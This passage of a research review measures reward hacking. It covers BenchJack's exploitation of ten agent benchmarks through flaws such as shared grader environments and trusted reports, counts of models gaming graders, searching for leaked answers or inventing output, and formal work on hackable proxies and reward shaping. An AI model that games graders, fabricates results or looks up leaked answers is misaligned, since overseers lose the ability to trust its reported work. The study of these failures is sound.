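- The grader runs code that the agent supplied.
- A language model acts as judge, and text in the agent's answer can sway it.
- The grader accepts any answer that contains certain words.
- The grader checks something easier than the task itself.
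- The grader trusts a report, such as a list of test results, that the agent can influence.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need, such as unrestricted internet access.

Their auditing program, BenchJack, has a coding agent work out how a benchmark grades submissions, search for flaws of these eight kinds, and then write an exploit and run it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

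| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 500 | Trusted report |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 731 | Shared environment, trusted report |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 | Shared environment, trusted report |
| MLE-Bench | Machine learning | 75 | Reachable answers, easier check |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Shared environment |
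| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 89 | Shared environment |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer | 369 | Trusted report |
| WebArena | Websites | 812 | Reachable answers, word matching |
| NetArena | Computer networks | 5,030 | Runs the agent's code |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 903 | Runs the agent's code |

BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where it scored below 90%. It reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is, since one flaw that affects every task matters more than dozens that affect one task each.

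Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. Only four repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable because their graders were designed to share an environment with the agent, and a patch can't easily separate the two.

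Up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10% on the four benchmarks where the repairs had worked best (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack could find no further exploit, but a different attacker might still succeed. The result is also weak evidence about the other six benchmarks, which would need a new design.

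### Exploitable or exploited?

BenchJack measures whether a benchmark can be gamed, so a benchmark can be completely exploitable by this measure even if no published score on it came from gaming. BenchJack's coding agent was told to cheat and could read the benchmark's source code, while an ordinary agent has a task to do and usually can't see the grader.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, found that all four of its agent benchmarks were exploitable because agents could find solutions in leaked project history or on the web. The developers removed the leaked history, ran their models, and checked the runs with an AI judge and by hand. They found no significant reward hacking, but their check doesn't show what the models would have done with the history still in place.

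The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, according to its developers, but Wang and colleagues report that it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%.

### How often agents try

Three studies counted exploits over many runs. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents long engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave them software projects with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted loopholes in text games such as Wordle and Battleship, in a test called Hack-Verifiable TextArena.

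| Study | Models and runs | What counted as an exploit | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | 14 models, 26 tasks, 8 runs each (2,912 in all) | Commands that show the agent pursuing the score without doing the intended work, checked by hand | 1.3% |
| Desai and colleagues | 13 pairings of a model with agent software, 20 tasks, 5 runs each (1,300 in all) | At least one exploit-like action, according to an analysis using an AI judge | 13.8% |
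| Roth and colleagues | 12 models, 21 games, 5 runs of three games each | Any use of a planted loophole, detected automatically | 17.2% on average |

The OWE-Bench rate is about a tenth of the SWE-Marathon rate. Part of the difference may come from the definitions, because Cole and colleagues left out 11 borderline cases, while Desai and colleagues counted actions as slight as probing the grader. But when Desai and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent submitted work containing a deliberate bypass, the rate was still 10.2%. The studies had no model in common, so the newer models in OWE-Bench may be less prone to gaming the benchmark, or its tasks may offer fewer opportunities to do so.

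Models also differ widely within each study. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. In OWE-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of attempts, at 5.3%, but 7 of its 11 attempts were on the same task.

These attempts hardly affected the scores. None of the 132 bypasses in SWE-Marathon earned a reward. Eight of the 38 attempts in OWE-Bench did, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero. This changed no model's rank and moved no model's average by more than 0.13 points. Both benchmarks had strong defences, which included testing before release with agents told to cheat. Similar attempts on a less protected benchmark could have succeeded, as they did for IQuest-Coder-V1. Both counts may miss exploits that leave no visible trace.

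Overfitting was a much larger problem in OWE-Bench than cheating. Agents could test their work on sample cases, but the benchmark scored it on hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare the two, the work scored an average of 18 points higher on the sample cases. Two of these tasks deliberately take their hidden cases from a different setting, and excluding those tasks reduces the gap to 12 points. If the benchmark had scored agents on the sample cases, Gemini 4 Argon would have risen from eighth place to fifth without cheating.

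### When agents look for a shortcut

The 17.2% from the text games comes from environments deliberately built with loopholes, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary benchmarks. Roth and colleagues planted hidden answers, faulty game rules and files that exposed an opponent's instructions or let the agent change what the opponent read. Model averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also varied by type of loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer but exploited faulty rules in 28% of runs.

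Automatic detection avoids the errors of an AI judge, but it can't establish intent. An agent may open a file while exploring or break a faulty rule by mistake. Repetition is better evidence of intent. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row, a model that had used the loophole once almost always used it again.

Roth and colleagues also found that most models exploited the loopholes more often when they made three of the games harder in stages, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Gui found a similar pattern in coding. He ran nine models three times each on 20 repair tasks from outside any public benchmark, in a sealed environment that contained no answers. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 searched for the official repair anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's only flagged search was a reasonable step in that task. Gui believes the others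 learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, but he didn't test this.

There is more direct evidence that training contributes to such gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty and the grading script checked only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and invented a summary. In another, a sales assistant could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales.

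Every leading model tested exploited at least some of the situations. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Each result in the sales test came from 100 runs, and two coding tests used 80 problems each.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of exploits rose in all four, by 32% to 170% of its starting value. The average rise was 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others. Some of this may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress to reach the loophole. But the models had not trained on these tasks, so the habit, or the skill behind it, seems to carry over from training.

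### Tests that reject correct work

A faulty test can also make an agent look worse than it is. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function with a name that the problem description never mentioned.
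- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. An agent that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left only about 3 points for honest improvement.

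Some models passed the faulty tests because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem description left out. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce official fixes or problem descriptions from memory. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels "Flawed".

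Wang and colleagues say this audit found tests that accept wrong solutions, but OpenAI reported finding tests that reject correct ones. The benchmark does also contain tests that accept wrong solutions. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's problems without a correct repair.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it showed fewer signs that its problems had leaked into training data. Three months later, BenchJack scored nearly 100% on it without solving any of the problems. Memorization helped less on the new benchmark, but the grading was still easy to subvert.

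### What is new

Most of these faults have counterparts in the older suites. Overly strict tests make a correct fix look like a failure, much as the score counter in Asterix made excellent play look poor. Work that handles only the sample cases in OWE-Bench is like a Procgen agent that can play only its training levels.

A coding agent can often change files on the machine that computes its score, while an Atari agent could affect its score only through its joystick moves. Language-model agents also bring habits and knowledge from earlier training, so they may look for a loophole the first time they see a task. The Q*bert agent found its million-point bug during long training on that game.

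The biggest change is that these agents can read what the task is for. The CoastRunners agent received points and pictures, and was never told to finish the race. A coding agent reads a description of the bug it is supposed to fix, so if it searches for the official answer instead, it is less likely to have misunderstood the request. Roth and colleagues published reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules of a game before breaking them.

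Because these agents can read instructions, developers can also tell them not to cheat. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking, all five models they tested did it less, though none stopped. In the test with the empty file, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they couldn't complete. The rate of invented summaries then fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate was 7%. The CoastRunners agent couldn't be instructed this way, so only a change to the reward or the game could have kept it out of the lagoon.

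But written instructions can be ambiguous, which makes exploits harder to count. The standard instructions in the text games did not say whether the agent could read other files. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the model is told that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They count choosing that answer as gaming, but a model could reasonably take the statement about points as an instruction to choose it.

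## How often has divergence been found where someone counted?

Studies that counted cases of divergence have found it in anywhere from none to nine-tenths of the cases they examined. Differences between agents explain only part of this range. The studies also define divergence differently and report it as a share of different things, whether benchmarks, tasks, trained agents or single runs. Estimating an overall rate would require checking a random sample of published benchmark scores against the intended tasks, and nobody seems to have done this.

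### Four denominators

A rate needs a denominator, the number of cases in which a divergence could have occurred. Four are in use:

- Benchmarks: the share of test suites that contain a fault.
- Tasks: the share of games, battles or coding problems in a suite that have the fault.
- Trained agents: the share of finished policies that diverge.
- Runs: the share of single episodes or attempts in which a divergence happens.

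The rate for the million-point bug in Q\*bert depends on what is counted. If we count benchmarks, the rate is one out of one, because the Atari suite has the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on eight Atari games, and the bug inflated their published score in one of them (12.5%). Of the three networks they trained on Q\*bert with the same settings, one triggered the bug (33%), and it did so in 8 of its 30 runs (27%). If the other two networks also had 30 runs each, the rate across all three is 8 of 90 (9%). In that case, neither of the other two could have triggered the bug, because a single million-point run would have raised its average above 32,000.

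Rates per benchmark tend to be the highest, because one bad task makes the whole suite count as faulty. If each game independently had a 2% chance of containing an exploitable bug, about 70% of 60-game suites would contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Rates per run can look more precise than they are, because thousands of runs may come from a handful of tasks. In OWE-Bench, most of Gemini 4 Argon's exploit attempts were on one task, so the study's 2,912 runs provide much less information than 2,912 separate tasks would.

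### Catalogues of cases

The best-known evidence on reward hacking comes from catalogues, which have no denominator. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, started a public list of specification gaming in April 2018 with 30 examples. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 and called such behaviours "common". A copy of the list from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. Its most recent case dates from 2021, which probably reflects how often people submitted examples rather than how often agents found loopholes.

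Sixty cases show that loopholes take many forms, but not how common they are, because nobody knows how many agents people examined to find them. The rate would be 10% if the cases came from 600 agents and 0.1% if they came from 60,000.

Few of the entries concern the standard suites. By a rough count, seven describe agents that trained on an Atari game's own score, one describes a standard MuJoCo task in which a cheetah cartwheels, and none involves Procgen. The rest range from simulated creatures that grew tall and fell over to gain speed to a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

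The catalogues also overlap. At least 14 of the 62 entries come from a 2020 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues, which covers artificial life and evolutionary computation, so adding the two totals would count those cases twice.

*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, is a sequel to that collection. Its 26 accounts represent the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 of the accounts (62%) are newly documented. It mostly leaves out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model would misbehave, so it is better evidence about ordinary research. But it includes successes such as AlphaGo's move 37, so 26 isn't a count of failures. Dharna and colleagues were also looking for new stories, which means the 62% isn't an estimate of how many cases go unpublished.

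### Cases that go missing

Selection can push the apparent rate up or down. People tell stories about burning boats, and nobody submits an agent that simply finished the race, so a reader of the catalogues will tend to overestimate how often agents misbehave. Missing cases have the opposite effect:

recorded cases = agents trained × rate of divergence × share noticed × share written up

If 10% of agents diverged, researchers noticed a fifth of these cases, and they wrote up a tenth of the cases they noticed, the record would contain only 0.2% of all agents. The catalogues give the number of recorded cases, but nobody has measured the total number of agents, the share that diverge, the share of those cases that researchers notice, or the share of noticed cases that they write up.

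Krakovna's list omits even some published cases. Toromanoff and colleagues named five Atari games with reward loops, but the 2024 copy of the list includes only one of them, Elevator Action. Developers also fix many faults before anyone outside the team sees them, as the StarCraft designers did when their agents ran off the battlefield. It is right to exclude such cases when measuring how often published scores mislead, but excluding them understates how often agents exploit loopholes during training. Other faults go unnoticed because the behaviour looks normal, as when simulated robots learned to hop from recordings with every reward set to zero.

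A loophole can also go undiscovered until a better algorithm is tested. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues in NetHack, where the task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent received extra rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress. It recorded success in 40% of attempts, which was unprecedented, but it had never left the first level. Instead, it sought out and ate a yellow mold, which made the character hallucinate, so the monsters on the screen kept changing appearance at random. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. Earlier algorithms tested on the task had not found this exploit, so a count based on them would have put the rate of exploitation at zero.

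The starting point of training also matters. In another of their accounts, an agent in the building game Minecraft found a glitch that credited it with items it had never made. A version of the agent that had first learned from recordings of the opening minutes of human play did not learn to exploit the glitch, although the game and the reward were the same. A divergence rate measured for one combination of task and training method may therefore not hold when either changes.

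### Three definitions

Researchers who do have a denominator still disagree about what to count. Their definitions fall into three groups:

- An unearned score is a high score from an agent that leaves the intended task undone, like the CoastRunners boat.
- Unintended behaviour is anything the designers didn't want the agent to do, whether it scores well or badly.
- A fragile score is one that collapses after a change that leaves the goal the same, such as moving the coin in CoinRun.

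The Atari loops show how much the rate depends on which kind of divergence is counted. Toromanoff and colleagues found loops in 5 of 61 games, so the rate of unintended behaviour is 8%. The rate of unearned scores may be zero because the loops earned few points, although such a score could still look good against a low human reference score. Toromanoff and colleagues did not test the agents in altered games, so their results don't provide a rate of fragile scores.

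If the 61 games were a random sample of similar games, the 95% confidence interval for the 8% figure would run from about 4% to 18%. Most of the games had only one training run per agent, so a loop that appears in one run out of five would usually be missed. Toromanoff and colleagues also report finding the loops along the way and don't describe a procedure for checking every game, so five is probably a minimum.

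Other studies do document unearned scores in the Atari games Q\*bert, Road Runner and Montezuma's Revenge. Krakovna's list adds a pinball game, in which the agent nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch. That makes four of the 61 games (7%), or three (5%) if nudging is considered a legitimate part of pinball. These figures include a game if any agent in any study found such an exploit, so they are not comparable with the 8%, which comes from one team's agents.

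### A direct count, and its problems

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report that three experts labelled 2,156 training episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The rate was 28.7% in Atari games and 16.2% in MuJoCo tasks. Agreement between the experts was high.

However, they judged the agents against an objective chosen for the study, which for MuJoCo was energy efficiency. The designers of tasks like Half Cheetah mainly wanted speed, so a cheetah that runs fast but wastes energy does the intended task and could still count as hacking here. Three of the 15 environments were also built to provoke hacking, which presumably raises the overall figure, though not the separate figures for Atari and MuJoCo.

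The paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. A rate of 21.3% means that about 459 of the 2,156 labelled episodes involved hacking, but the paper elsewhere describes all of them as "non-hacking" and uses them to train a program on normal behaviour. The full data set has 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds, which is about 20 episodes per training run if every combination ran. Yet the paper says that hacking emerges between episodes 200 and 800. In that case the episodes must be a sample, and the rate depends on how the researchers chose them. The 21.3% is therefore weak evidence about the standard suites.

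For language-model agents, Roth and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o3 model engaged in reward hacking in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. This is an actual rate per run, but it covers only one older model on one benchmark.

### Counts side by side

The table lists these figures alongside the counts from earlier sections. Studies in the last group tested whether a policy could score well without the intended skill, not whether ordinary agents do.

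| What the researchers counted | Share | Type of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a bypass earned reward, SWE-Marathon | 0 of 1,300 (0%) | Unearned score | Desai and colleagues |
| Runs in which an exploit raised the score, OWE-Bench | 8 of 2,912 (0.3%) | Unearned score | Cole and colleagues |
| Runs of one Q\*bert network that triggered the bug | 8 of 30 (27%) | Unearned score | Chrabaszcz and colleagues |
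| Successful searches of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge whose best result used a bug | 51 of 57 (89%) | Unearned score | *Go-Explore* |
| Runs with an exploit attempt, OWE-Bench | 38 of 2,912 (1.3%) | Unintended behaviour | Cole and colleagues |
| Atari games with a reward loop | 5 of 61 (8%) | Unintended behaviour | Toromanoff and colleagues |
| Runs with an exploit-like action, SWE-Marathon | 13.8% of 1,300 | Unintended behaviour | Desai and colleagues |
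| Runs that used a planted loophole, text games | 17.2% on average | Unintended behaviour | Roth and colleagues |
| Training episodes that experts labelled as hacking | 21.3% of 2,156 | Unintended behaviour | Shihab and colleagues |
| Pairs of navigation agents that ranked differently on a real robot | 9 of 36 (25%) | Fragile score | Kadian and colleagues |
| Altered Atari games in which IMPALA lost over half its score | 10 of 15 (67%) | Fragile score | *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* |
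| Pong agents that collapsed when the opponent froze | 5 of 6 (83%) | Fragile score | *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* |
| Offline datasets on which wrong rewards worked | 6 to 9 of 15 (40–60%) | Possible without the skill | Li and colleagues |
| StarCraft scenarios with a good open-loop policy | 8 of 12 (67%) | Possible without the skill | Ellis and colleagues |
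| Language-agent benchmarks with near-perfect scores for no work | 9 of 10 (90%) | Possible without the skill | Wang and colleagues |

Some of the highest rates come from tasks where researchers already knew of a fault or suspected one. The 89% for Montezuma's Revenge comes from searches of a single game with a known bug. The 90% for language-agent benchmarks and the 1.3% for OWE-Bench also suggest that chances to exploit a fault are far more common than actual exploitation, though OWE-Bench's unusually strong defences may widen the gap.

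Even within one study, the rate can depend on how divergence is defined. For SWE-Marathon, it is 13.8% if every exploit-like action counts and zero if only rewarded bypasses count.

### Why 10 of 15 is not a base rate

In HackAtari, IMPALA lost more than half its score on 16 of 32 game alterations (50%). The researchers had selected 15 of these alterations because most agents did badly on them, and choosing cases by their outcome raises the failure rate. The rate was 10 of 15 (67%) in that group and 6 of 17 (35%) among the rest.

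Without the two games in which people also did worse, IMPALA still failed in 8 of 13 (62%), so unfair alterations don't account for the high rate. Changes in how objects looked may account for some of it, because three of IMPALA's ten failures (Amidar, Boxing and Breakout) followed such a change.

Even the 50% is not a base rate, because it covers only the 17 games for which trained agents were publicly available, while HackAtari contains more than 224 alterations across more than 33 games. IMPALA also coped best of the agents that learn from the screen image, so the figure for a typical agent would be higher. Sampling randomly from all the alterations would help, but people invented those alterations, and there is no natural population of changes to a game. Any rate of fragile scores therefore partly reflects the choice of changes.

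### What published papers check

Researchers have rarely counted flawed rewards in published papers. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found several widespread problems in the rewards of 19 publications on self-driving. No one seems to have done a comparable review of the standard benchmark suites or surveyed practitioners about how often they see such faults.

A survey in *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers seldom look for divergence. It covered 144 reinforcement learning papers with experiments from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Of these, 131 (91%) compared performance on benchmarks, and 51 (35%) included what the survey calls scientific testing, a controlled experiment on how an algorithm works. So between 80 and 93 of the papers benchmarked an algorithm without any such experiment. Scientific testing covers many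 questions besides shortcuts and exploits, such as how sensitive an algorithm is to its settings, so the share of papers whose tests could have revealed a divergence is probably well below 35%. The absence of a reported divergence is therefore little evidence that there was none.

Jordan and colleagues also doubt that ordinary benchmark results can support a ranking of algorithms, even if every score is sound. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks to learn the true averages almost exactly. Then they simulated studies of realistic size by sampling from those results. The usual confidence intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds per algorithm on each task, and finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands. Fewer are enough when one algorithm is clearly better, but many published improvements are small. Highly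 cited papers often use only one, three or five seeds. This also makes divergence harder to count, because a ranking that changes after an exploit is removed might have changed by chance anyway.

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested whether results carry over between two versions of the Hopper task, one in OpenAI's Gym library and the other in the DeepMind Control Suite. The DeepMind version has an extra joint, limits the reward at each step to between 0 and 1, and lets the episode continue after a fall. Voelcker and colleagues trained algorithms from scratch on each version, with 30 seeds. Two model-based methods, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat the widely used SAC in the Gym version but earned no reward in the DeepMind version, where SAC made some progress.

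Voelcker and colleagues suspected the different treatment of falls, so they also trained the methods in the Gym version without ending episodes early. SAC and ALM scored about as well as before and only MBPO struggled, so early termination can't explain the whole difference. Another model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well in the DeepMind version, so not all model-based methods fail there. The result concerns algorithms, not trained agents, since every agent was newly trained. It also covers only one robot, which the researchers picked to make a point, so it can't show how often scores diverge. But it undermines the common inference that an algorithm that scores well on Hopper is good at hopping tasks. The researchers note that papers rarely justify their choice of benchmark, and want the study of benchmarks to become its own research field.

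Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, warns that focusing on performance can lead researchers to overfit their methods to the standard benchmarks, which makes the methods harder to transfer to new problems. Castro still argues that Atari, which many consider saturated, is useful for studying how agents learn. An odd loop in an agent's behavior is informative in such a study, because the goal is not a high score.

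### The range for each definition

| Definition | What the counts support | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned score | 0–0.3% of runs on two well-defended benchmarks, and 5–7% of Atari games at least once | Undetected cases, and much higher rates where a loophole is open |
| Unintended behaviour | About 1–30% of runs by language-model agents, and at least 8% of Atari games | What counts as unintended, and large differences between models |
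| Fragile score | About 35–67% of the changes tested on one Atari agent | Who chose the changes, and whether the agent was merely confused |

Each of these ranges spans results from different studies. It is not a confidence interval, and a new study could easily fall outside it. The range for unearned scores is the most likely to be too low, because an unearned score is counted only if somebody notices that it was undeserved. For instance, the answers that IQuest-Coder-V1 copied on SWE-bench counted towards its published score until someone checked.

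It is also unclear whether the rates are rising or falling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reviewed the evidence in September 2026. Its review, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes mixed results on whether more capable models hack their rewards more often, although the hacks have become more sophisticated. Rates also differ so widely among models of similar age that an average depends heavily on which models a study includes.

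## Can a reward function be checked before any agent is trained on it?

A reward function is a formula, so designers can calculate how it would score bad behaviour and catch some faults before training an agent. These checks take little effort, and most of the reward functions in one review of self-driving research failed them. However, they can only detect reward functions that favour the wrong behaviour, and only if someone thinks to test a behaviour that exposes the fault.

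### When a proxy is safe

The reward in a benchmark often stands in for something that is harder to measure. Researchers call such a stand-in a proxy, and they call the formula that would capture exactly what the designers want the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can go wrong. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

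proxy return of π′ > proxy return of π, but true return of π′ < true return of π

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point for each clean room, but the proxy reward leaves out one or two of the rooms.

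| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy without the kitchen | Proxy with only the attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy without the kitchen is unhackable, but only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also clean a room with some probability, this proxy becomes hackable too. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both, so switching from the first to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

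Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies includes those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same. The same is true if the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. But for a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist, provided that the policies don't all behave identically.

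The proof is simplest when a policy can be chosen at random at the start of each episode. If a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is trivial, one policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. A mixture follows the best policy in some share of episodes and the worst in the rest, and both returns rise steadily with that share. If some other policy had the same true return as the 60% mixture but the same proxy return as the 40% mixture, the 50% mixture would have a higher proxy return and a lower true return than that policy, and the proxy would be hackable. So each policy must match a single mixture on both measures, and the two rewards therefore rank all policies identically.

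Nearly every useful proxy is hackable, so hackability is a poor way to tell good benchmark rewards from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also covers good behaviour that the proxy fails to reward, which is less worrying because an agent is unlikely to stumble on it. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change in the process.

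*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a looser definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than a chosen reference policy. This is closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, but it is hard to apply in advance, because finding the policy that maximises the proxy usually requires training.

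### Bonuses that cannot pay for circling

Designers often add bonuses for progress to help an agent learn faster, a practice known as reward shaping. These bonuses can teach the agent to do something other than the intended task. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a bonus for getting closer, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly.

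Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent what it gained.

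Suppose an agent can circle through three states, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 5 and 10, and γ is 0.9. The table compares the potential-based bonus with one that gives 5 points for each step forward and subtracts nothing for going back.

| Move | Simple progress bonus | Potential-based bonus | Potential-based bonus, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B to C | 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |
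| C to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0.81 × −10 = −8.1 |
| Full circle | 10 | −1.5 | 0 |

The simple bonus gives 10 points for every circle, while the discounted value of the potential-based bonus is zero. On any path, the potentials between the first and last states cancel, so the total bonus after T steps is γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, so in a task that never ends the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does. In a task that ends, that term remains, so the designer should set the potential of every final state to zero.

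Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus changes the best policy in some environment, unless it merely rescales the reward. Their guarantee only ensures that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, so it would not have helped in CoastRunners, where the points for targets were the original reward. Many designers also do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses.

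### The loop check

A designer can check whether circling earns more reward than doing the task by comparing the total for each. In a hypothetical race, reaching the finish line earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. The course also has a loop of targets, and each circle of it takes 10 steps and earns 30 points. If an episode can last 1,000 steps, an agent has time for 100 circles, which earn 3,000 points. That is three times the reward for finishing, and 34 circles are enough to exceed it.

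Most agents train on discounted rewards, so the designer should repeat the sum with discounting. The right-hand column uses γ = 0.99.

| Behaviour | Points | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Finish after 100 steps | 1,000 | 366 |
| Finish after 200 steps | 1,000 | 134 |
| Circle for 1,000 steps | 3,000 | 284 |
| Circle for 800 steps, then finish in 200 | 3,400 | 284 |

With discounting, circling earns more reward than finishing only if the race takes more than about 125 steps. A fast agent would therefore earn more by finishing, even though circling gives both fast and slow agents a higher published score.

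The last row also shows why a larger finishing bonus is not enough. If finishing earned 4,000 points, an agent that circled forever would score less than one that raced. But an agent could still circle for 800 steps and then finish, for a total of 6,400 points. Awarding points for each target only once removes the problem, because the loop then earns only 30 points in total.

The arithmetic is simple, but the designer has to know that the loop exists. A reasonable way to look for loops is to list every reward an agent can collect more than once, with the shortest time between collections. In Bank Heist, the list would include the bonuses that reappear when the player changes level. Rewards for forward speed, as in Half Cheetah, need less attention, because an agent that runs backwards loses the reward it gained by running forwards.

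### Eight checks on driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight sanity checks of this kind and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten of the papers in detail, usually writing to the researchers for missing information. The number of papers differs between checks because some rewards remained unclear.

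| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward include hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the middle of the lane? | Yes in 13 of 19 |
| Order of preference | Does a car that crashes halfway earn more than one that stays parked? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Does the reward favour driving even with a higher crash rate than a drunk teenager's? | Yes in 9 of 9 |
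| Loopholes | Does the reward encourage bad behaviour that an agent could learn? | No drastic cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out something important, such as passenger comfort? | Yes in 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Does the reward count the same outcome twice? | No count given |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent drove well? | Yes in 8 of 8 |
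| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the task's definition? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

A failure on any of the last three is only a warning. Whether attributes are missing is also a matter of judgement, because there is no agreed list of everything a driving reward should include.

The risk check asks how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, a crash costs 50 and staying parked earns nothing. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

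10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

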